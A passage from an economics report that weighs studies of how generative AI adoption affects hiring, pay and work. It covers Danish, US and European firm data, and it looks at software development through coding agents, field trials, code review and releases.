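The early date matters because firms that still avoid AI are becoming unusual, which makes them a poor comparison group for firms that adopt it today. The share of surveyed firms using AI, mostly to generate text and code, rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), a podcast page, puts the current share at 59%.

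Two invented law firms illustrate the last two steps:

| | Growth before 2023 | Staff in January 2023 | Expected two years later | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 4% a year | 50 | 54.1 | 51 | 5.7% |
| Non-adopter | 1% a year | 50 | 51.0 | 51 | 0% |

Both firms grew by one person, so comparing their changes in headcount would show no difference. But the adopter has almost 6% fewer employees than its earlier growth trend would have produced, although nobody lost a job. In the actual data, the gap was also about 6% after two years, and it reached 11% by late 2025.

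The gap comes entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended up about 15% below their earlier path, while larger adopters stayed on theirs. The typical small adopter also grew less than the typical small non-adopter, so a few collapsing firms don't explain the result. The fastest-growing firms in the two groups grew at similar rates.

Employment at firms that adopted AI was 25% below its expected path in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations. The shortfall was larger among young, university-educated workers. Large adopters also shifted employment from exposed to less exposed occupations without reducing their total headcount. As in the Stanford payroll study, firms hired fewer people but did not push more people out. The number of staff with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below its expected path.

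Wages at adopters did not change relative to wages at non-adopters. This does not rule out an effect of AI on wages, because both groups recruit from the same labour market. If AI lowered the going rate for junior lawyers, both groups would pay less, and comparing them would show no difference.

The effect on the whole economy is small because the adopters whose employment fell behind employ few people. For example, if they employed 5% of the workforce, a 15% shortfall would be 0.75% of total employment, even if none of the people they would otherwise have hired found other work. Industries exposed to AI did lose employment, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. The rest occurred because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway.

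Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, thinks the people whom adopters didn't hire found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, an article in the newspaper Børsen, reports that Krogstrup sees the result as a concrete sign that firms are adapting but won't call it a sign that AI is taking Danish jobs. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that adoption caused the gap.

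### An earlier Danish study that found no gap

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including lawyers, accountants, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and Statistics Denmark linked their answers to records of their pay, hours and jobs.

The results for individual workers show why simply comparing users with non-users misleads. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces without encouragement, but all of that difference existed before ChatGPT came out. After its release, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who reported saving more than an hour a day, saw no change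 in earnings.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also showed no change in total hours, again with effects above 2% ruled out. So the two Danish studies agree about pay but disagree about employment:

| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an adopter | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Workplaces where staff reported in late 2024 that the employer encourages chatbots |
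| Comparison group | Firms reporting no AI use | Workplaces that don't encourage chatbots |
| Coverage | Firms across industries | Workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations |
| Last records | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Employment | 6% below path after two years, then 11% | No change; effects above 2% ruled out |
| Pay | No change | No change |

Bonin and colleagues found a gap as large as 11% because their data run later than Humlum and Vestergaard's. But the gap was already about 6% around the time Humlum and Vestergaard's records end, so the later data don't explain why Bonin and colleagues found a gap at all.

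The comparison groups probably explain more. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work even at workplaces with no encouragement, training or company chatbot. If AI reduces hiring there too, the gap between the groups shrinks. But more than two-thirds of the comparison group would have had to respond just as adopters did for this alone to bring a 6% gap below 2%. That seems unlikely, since only 7% of workers at those workplaces used chatbots every day.

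Many of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots may also have started only in 2024, which left little time for hiring to change. Together, these two problems could explain the contrast. If 41% of the comparison group responded like adopters, a gap of 6% would shrink to about 3.5%. If half of the adopters had also started too recently to respond, the gap would shrink further, to about 1.8%, just inside the range that Humlum and Vestergaard can't rule out. The one-half is a guess, but anyone with access to the data could replace it by limiting the sample to workplaces that had encouraged chatbots since 2023.

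Firm size may also matter, because a gap limited to small firms is harder to see if large employers dominate a sample. The occupations studied may matter too, since a school, for example, can encourage its teachers to use chatbots without changing how many teachers it needs.

Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at young workers, whose share of employment had fallen in several of the exposed occupations. The estimates show no extra fall at workplaces that adopted chatbots, and they rule out one larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged employees to use chatbots, so adoption could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a national decline of about 0.6 points, or almost a quarter of it.

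### American firms that advertise for AI staff

The United States has no comparable official records, so in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identified adopters from job adverts. They searched nearly 200 million adverts for words such as "ChatGPT" and used a language model to pick out those recruiting someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert. They then used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment at 281,111 firms.

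Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and kept doing so. The junior decline came mainly from slower hiring and was larger in occupations exposed to AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and quarter. This removes the effect of anything that hits a firm's whole staff equally, such as losing a big client, and it gave the same 9% estimate. It can't remove the effect of a shock that makes adopters cut juniors in particular, as an ordinary downturn can, since not hiring a graduate is cheaper than dismissing a partner. They tested one such shock, unexpected changes in interest rates, and found no evidence that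 it affects juniors at adopters differently.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to install AI. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advert before 2023, compared with around 400 a month through 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. But when the researchers aligned firms by the date of their first advert, junior employment showed no significant change beforehand and started falling about two quarters afterwards. That supports an effect of adoption itself and is some evidence against the idea that firms cut hiring in advance.

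The advert is also a narrow test of adoption. Only 3.7% of the firms met it, so the comparison group includes most firms whose staff use chatbots, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. Adopters are also larger, with an average of 546 employees against 108 at non-adopters. About half of adopters are in information or professional services, compared with roughly a fifth of non-adopters.

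Large firms may be replacing junior jobs with other jobs, which would reconcile the size pattern with the Danish one, in which only small adopters fell behind. Large Danish adopters did move away from exposed occupations while their headcount stayed on trend, and senior employment kept growing at the American ones.

### What firms report when asked

Researchers can also survey managers, who mostly report little change. Humlum and Vestergaard cite *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 study by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors, which found that firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia used generative AI widely but saw only limited effects on employment and productivity. In Singapore, as described earlier, firms were about three times as likely to report redesigning roles as cutting staff. About half of the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

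The US Census Bureau's business survey has asked separately about tasks and headcount. In the results for late 2023 and early 2024, firms with AI often reported using it for tasks that workers had done, but few reported a drop in headcount. This fits the view of jobs as bundles of tasks, since a lawyer whose search is done by AI still has four other tasks.

Such answers are consistent with a 6% gap. In the invented law firm, the manager could truthfully report that headcount had gone up by one. The three people the firm would otherwise have hired don't appear in any records, and the manager may attribute the slower hiring to a quiet year. Managers can also overstate AI's effect, because one who has to explain job cuts may blame AI rather than admit to weak sales.

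Other surveys compare employment at firms that use AI with employment at firms that do not, instead of asking firms to judge AI's effect. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026) describes a European Central Bank analysis that made this comparison, adjusting for differences such as firms' size, age, profitability and investment. Almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 60% of those with fewer than ten. Those shares are well above the official Danish figure of 43% for 2025, even though Denmark is among Europe's heaviest users of AI, so the surveys must differ in their samples or their definitions of use. A firm where one person occasionally consults a chatbot could count as an adopter in one survey but not in another.

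### Whether adoption explains the gap

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the reasons for their choice may also affect hiring. A firm trying to save money might buy AI licences and freeze recruitment in the same month. A fast-growing firm might adopt AI because it can't find enough staff.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between firms. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a set of June slides on an earlier version of the Danish study, reports a gap of about 8% between adopters and non-adopters over two years. Giving more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size, hours and pay before 2023 widened the gap to about 14%, so differences in these characteristics had made it look smaller. Reweighting can't adjust for a firm's plan to cut costs, because no register records it.

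The estimated paths may also be wrong. Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their paths before 2023, but this is weak evidence that the paths are right, because they were fitted to those same years. Many firms were recovering from the pandemic in those years and hiring unusually fast. Suppose adopters grew four percentage points a year faster than normal in 2021 and 2022, while non-adopters grew at their normal rate. As adopters' growth returned to normal, a gap of about 11% would open by late 2025 even if AI had no effect, and it would widen steadily, as the observed gap did.

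This explanation is probably incomplete, because it would have to account for why large adopters stayed on their paths. Fitting the paths to growth in 2018 and 2019 would be a good check, since the monthly records go back that far.

In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US. They tried to remove the influence of firms' own choices by predicting each European firm's AI adoption from the adoption rate among similar American firms, which doesn't depend on the European firm's hiring plans. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no negative effect on employment.

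The approach fails if something else affected similar firms on both continents, such as a slump in technology spending that slowed hiring everywhere. Yearly accounts may also be too coarse for this question. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their own analysis with annual balance sheets, the results were compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 5% rise.

#### Effects on rivals

Adoption can also change employment at firms that don't adopt, which distorts the comparison. In these invented cases, adopters and non-adopters would each have had 100 employees without AI:

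| What happens | Adopters | Non-adopters | Measured gap | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters hire fewer people and rivals take them on | 94 | 106 | −11% | No change |
| Adopters win clients from their rivals | 100 | 94 | +6% | −3% |
| Every firm cuts hiring because it expects AI to improve | 94 | 94 | 0% | −6% |

The measured gap between adopters and non-adopters is largest when no jobs disappear and zero when most disappear. Krogstrup's account of Denmark is close to the top row of the table, and the June slides show employment at non-adopters doing well.

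Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on rivals are small in their data, because adopters whose own employment and pay haven't changed can hardly affect other firms. They add that 99.5% of non-users reported no effect of AI on their earnings. The first argument is weaker for the bottom row, because firms can react to AI they expect without adopting any. Bonin and colleagues can't make that argument, because the adopters in their data did change.

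### Slower hiring and who does the work

Even if adoption caused the gap, AI might not be doing the work that new hires would have done. Existing lawyers may draft faster with AI and so need fewer junior colleagues. The wage register would look the same if AI did the drafting alone.

Hosseini and Lichtinger have the most direct evidence on tasks. They matched 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to O*NET and found that more exposed tasks tended to disappear from adopters' junior adverts more than from non-adopters', though the difference was only marginally significant. Senior adverts showed no such pattern, and tasks typical of senior staff didn't move into junior adverts. This suggests that junior jobs lost exposed tasks without gaining more advanced ones.

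When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about their tasks, 85% of chatbot users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks. The share who had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI was about 8% at workplaces without AI initiatives and about 17% at workplaces with them. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking quality or compliance, much like the supervisory roles in the company case studies. Work can therefore change substantially without any visible change in hours or pay.

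To find out why adopters hire less, researchers would need to link the wage register to usage records and to the hours staff spend on each task. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Why the firm hires fewer juniors | What the linked records should show |
|---|---|
| AI does the juniors' tasks | Staff hand over whole tasks and spend few hours on them |
| Existing staff do those tasks with AI | Staff spend more hours on them, in sessions they share with AI |
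| The firm expects AI to do the tasks later | Hiring falls while AI use is still low |
| The firm is cutting costs generally | Hiring falls as much in jobs that AI barely touches |
| The firm now buys the work from outside | Payments to freelancers or contractors rise |

The 25% and 7% shortfalls in Denmark are evidence against general cost-cutting as the full explanation. But they don't distinguish between the top two rows, so they don't show whether AI is automating or augmenting work.

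Randomly assigning AI to firms would remove the bias that arises when firms choose whether to adopt it. The Copilot trial randomised workers within firms, so it couldn't measure the effect on a firm's hiring. A trial that randomised whole firms would need about 400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 percentage points in two-year employment growth, assuming that this growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 points. Few firms would now agree to go without AI for two years. A more realistic trial would give every firm basic access, then randomly select half to be offered training and company-wide tools that make heavy use more likely.

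## Software development: all the tests applied to one profession

Researchers know more about how programmers use AI than about how any other profession does. Programmers adopted it early, and they keep dated records of almost every change they make to their code, many of which are public. Researchers can therefore apply every test to programming and see how the results changed between 2022 and 2026.

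### From suggested lines to whole assignments

Developers build a new feature in roughly five steps: they specify what the software should do, then write, test, review and release the code. They save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. A release is a packaged version for users.

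Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which spread with GitHub Copilot in June 2022, suggests the next lines as the developer types. In early 2025 came agents that edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. By May 2025 developers could also give an agent a written assignment, leave it to work alone on a remote machine and get back a finished pull request. The division of work changed roughly like this:

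| Step | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Writing | Developer, with suggestions | AI, while the developer watches | AI |
| Testing | Developer | AI and developer | Mostly AI |
| Reviewing | Colleagues | Colleagues, with AI summaries | Colleagues, increasingly with AI reviewers |
| Releasing | Developer | Developer | Developer |

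Demirer, Musolff and Yang define augmentation and automation separately for each step:

Useful work = B × p + min(a, φ × r)

Here p is the time a developer spends producing something, and r is the time they spend reviewing what AI produced. B is how much AI multiplies the developer's own output, a is the amount AI produces, and φ is how much AI output a person can review in an hour. A tool augments a step if B is above 1, and partly automates it if φ is above zero. The step is fully automated if AI's output needs no review.

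In eight hours, a developer using autocomplete that multiplies output by 1.5 (B = 1.5) can produce 12 hours' worth of code. If reviewing an agent's code takes a quarter of the time needed to write it by hand (φ = 4), the developer can get through 32 hours' worth in the same eight hours, as long as the agent produces that much. By this definition, writing code went from augmented in 2022 to partly automated in 2025.

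Exposure scores did not capture this change, because a task gets the same label whether the developer accepts suggestions line by line or hands the whole task to the AI.

### How much developers hand over

In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI, by May 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would have taken a person over 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would have taken over eight hours.

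These figures count users who made at least one request that large, so they don't mean that a quarter of requests were. If every user made 30 requests and only 1% of all requests were worth over eight hours, about 26% of users would have made at least one. The share also rises when people use Codex more. Virtualization Review (2026) adds that the study measures how much text Codex produces rather than how much work it finishes, and that its strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff, who aren't typical users.

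Use is also uneven. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* reports that under 1% of consumers and 17% of people inside companies use agents like Codex.

Settings files are another source of evidence on delegation. Developers can write a "skill" file, which gives an agent reusable instructions for a recurring job. By July 2026, public GitHub repositories held about 3.8 million of these files. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI*, kept about 888,000 that were distinct, complete and related to work, and measured how closely their descriptions resembled the tasks listed in O*NET.

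A skill file is better evidence of delegation than a single chat because somebody took the trouble to write the procedure down. But the file may never have been run, and a programmer may have written a file on contract review without asking a lawyer. The study also covers only one date, so it can't show whether delegation is growing.

#### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can do alone. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.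 The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Delegation can be worthwhile even at a 50% success rate. By the earlier rule for trying AI first, a 27-hour assignment is worth delegating if the attempt and the check together take less than half that time, or 13.5 hours, of a developer's work. That leaves a lot of time for review, provided the review catches the failures.

The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the human completion times were systematically wrong, so a 27-hour horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours.

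The kind of task matters more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A colleague might refuse to merge code that passes every test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. The results suggest that AI is better at writing software than at deciding what to build, though it is improving at both.

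### Trials that became hard to run

Early trials tested tools that autocomplete code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly chosen developers access to such a tool. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

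For a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune, and they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

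| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers its second set of figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

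A few such omissions can hide the entire effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no saving.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some developers off joining. Participants who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence for how much larger.

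None of these trials had a group where AI did the tasks alone, so they can't detect synergy. This mattered less in 2022, when autocomplete could do nothing without a developer, but it matters a great deal now that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on its coding tasks.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

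The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none.

When He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months, they estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling in output occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show whether it came from AI, for example through better models, or from something else. Other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive people may use AI more because they have more to do.

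The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not game the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

#### What happened to review

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
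|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with a human reviewer fell from 89% in early 2025 to 68% in April 2026. This understates the growth in unreviewed work, because the number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, so the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

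People also approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The records can't show whether they read the code carefully first, as with the radiologists who accepted the AI's answer unexamined.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after AI-written code was added. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that works today but nobody understands well enough to change next year. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, faster than the number of new features, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

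Developers at every level from junior to staff engineer gained about equally, while managers gained the most, perhaps because AI let them write code again. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. The weaker result in older codebases fits METR's 2025 trial, which used mature projects.

This was an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on AI spending and plenty of new code. But code gets little review elsewhere too. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no outside review or comment, though many open-source projects have only one active developer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower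 than for the rest, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor. Contributors who ran fleets of agents had review rates below 30%. Their rates were already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, so part of the difference is due to the people rather than the tools.

### More code, few more releases

Merged pull requests are still an intermediate product. To find out how much reaches users, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

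| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The first two generations of AI coding tools raised commits by about 145% but releases by only 30%. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which is slightly unfair because only the 180% includes autonomous agents. The researchers couldn't isolate the agents' effect on releases.

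Part of it may have nothing to do with people. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the top row. The release figures also come from a much smaller group, since most developers had no releases beforehand to compare with. For two of the individual tools, the effect on releases was close to zero.

#### Why extra code doesn't become extra software

The main explanation is that each step needs both the output of the step before and some human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating or deciding what to ship. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means not easily at all. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one step by A and people put in the same effort as before, the next step's output is multiplied by:

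(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

The −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and θ is how much the next step initially depends on the incoming material. If θ is 0.5, an invented value, doubling the code raises the next step's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. If the code and people's effort at the next step both doubled, its output would double.

So once writing code takes little time, a faster writing tool adds almost nothing, but any tool that speeds up review adds a lot. This helps explain why the company in He and colleagues' study moved so quickly to AI reviewers. It also means the 30% could rise fast if firms come to trust automated review. The estimate describes how firms worked when the researchers measured them, and firms may later automate the steps that people did then.

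The value of additional software also depends on how much people use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, up to May 2026. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Either way, a developer who ships twice as many apps to the same number of users hasn't produced twice as much value.

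#### Better models or more practice

The two studies seem to conflict on why the gains grew. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the effect among the earliest adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They conclude that better models mattered more than practice. But the study by He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, and that AI users' lead over non-users didn't grow after any new model was released.

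The second result is weaker than it sounds because only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI after the last model release, and the comparison misses any improvement that reached everyone in the same month. Better models and learning within the firm probably both mattered. If models matter most, developers could end up delegating more work even if no one at the firm had learned or decided much.

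### Young developers

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the first version of their Stanford payroll study that employment of software developers aged 22–25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers grew. They have since changed how they match job titles, so the exact figure may be different now.

The fall among juniors is probably due to reduced hiring, since that drives the wider gap for young workers in exposed jobs. This also fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting a coding assistant, without reducing their total. Despite the fall among juniors, the number of US developers has grown since ChatGPT appeared.

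Technology firms had other reasons to hire fewer young people, having recruited unusually fast during the pandemic. Suppose firms normally hire 25 developers a year at age 22, and all of them stay, but in 2021 they hired 35. The number aged 22–25 is then 110 until 2025, when the 2021 hires turn 26 and the number drops to 100. This 9% fall happens without AI or any job losses. But it comes all at once in 2025, whereas the actual decline began soon after 2022, so firms must also have cut hiring.

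A change in American tax law may also explain why young developers' job prospects worsened. From 2022 firms had to spread the deduction for software development over five years, and could deduct only 10% in the first. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the US would owe tax on $900,000 of profit it didn't have, or $189,000 at the 21% rate. The rule made developers of every age more expensive, so it doesn't directly explain why only the young did worse, though firms short of cash often freeze junior hiring first. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work from 2025, so if the rule had been the main cause, young developers' prospects should have improved after that year.

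Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers in exposed occupations persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Causes specific to the software industry therefore can't explain the whole gap across the economy, but they could still explain much of the decline among young developers.

AI might reduce junior hiring even if juniors work well with it. At the company He and colleagues studied, junior developers gained from AI about as much as senior ones, but experienced people had limited time to review code. A new junior with an agent adds more pull requests for them to review. If this is why hiring falls, firms would want fewer juniors because they produce more code than experienced people can review, and would want more again if automated review became good enough. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a firm could by checking whether its teams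 with the longest review queues cut junior hiring most.

### The verdicts side by side

| Test | Verdict for developers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, applied step by step | Both | AI now does much of the writing; people still specify and release |
| Exposure scores | Unclear | High scores, identical for autocomplete and autonomous agents |
| Usage records | Automation | People give coding agents longer assignments and more autonomy than they give chatbots |
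| Experiments | Unclear | Gains over the person alone, but no group with AI alone, and keen users stayed away |
| Work inside firms | Both | AI wrote about 90% of one company's pull requests; people reviewed 68% of them |
| Adverts and freelance contracts | Unclear | Fewer posts for coding work, but posts don't show who does it instead |
| Employment across occupations | Unclear | Fewer young developers and more older ones, with several possible causes |
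| Firms with and without AI | Unclear | Fewer technical hires after adoption, but no drop in total technical staff |

Task-based tests mostly indicate that AI has taken over a large part of writing code. Demand-based tests can't distinguish a senior developer who writes faster with AI from an agent that works alone. They do suggest that AI may be a substitute for junior developers, but so far not for developers as a whole.

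#### Whether augmentation was a stage on the way

Writing code moved from augmentation toward automation. Developers shared the task with autocomplete in 2022 and were handing much of it to AI by 2026. The steps around coding also changed as Raisch and Krakowski predicted, since developers now spend more of their time writing assignments for AI and checking the results.

Here the reason was that better general models arrived from outside the firm, not the joint work between a firm's experts and the machine that they described. A firm that had never used autocomplete could have gone straight to agents.

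Delegation hasn't replaced shared work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang note that developers who adopted an autonomous agent then used supervised agents about five times as much as before, though some of them were probably becoming keener users of AI in general. Still, one person can both automate and augment more tasks in the same month, and a yearly percentage for each wouldn't show this.

Code review is the step to watch. At the company with the target, AI reviewers overtook human ones within months, a much faster change than the one in writing code. If people stop reviewing most changes, developers will be left to specify the work and take responsibility for it.

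#### Law, medicine and consulting

Demirer, Musolff and Yang warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Code is unusually easy to delegate because developers can run automatic tests in seconds, AI companies can use the same tests to train their models, and firms can usually undo a bad change within minutes.

A contract can't be tested the way code can. Its faults may surface years later in a dispute, and the firm can't withdraw it once both sides have signed. A law firm could adopt agents for drafting as quickly as software companies did for coding, but lawyers would have to do more of the checking themselves, so review should slow them down more than it does software companies. Some of a lawyer's work is closer to code, such as confirming that every cited case exists.

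In medicine, how easily AI's work can be checked depends on the task. A hospital can compare AI's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, which gives the model something like a test to learn from. Advice on whether an elderly patient should have an operation can't be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Licensing rules also keep a doctor responsible in both cases, while almost anyone may release an app.

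Consulting has few legal barriers to automation and even fewer tests of the work's quality. Clients can rarely tell whether a strategy was right, so a firm could hand over much of the analysis to AI without anyone noticing a drop in quality. Automation might therefore happen faster than in law, and errors might be harder to find.

Lee and colleagues' skill files offer some evidence on where this will be slow. Among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid ones have more tasks that resemble published skills, but among those that need a master's degree or more, better-paid ones have fewer. Either the work in those better-paid occupations is hard to write down in advance, or professionals with a say over their own work are choosing not to write it down. The second reason could weaken over time. OpenAI reports that its engineers were the first to make Codex their main AI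 tool, and that its legal department followed around April 2026.
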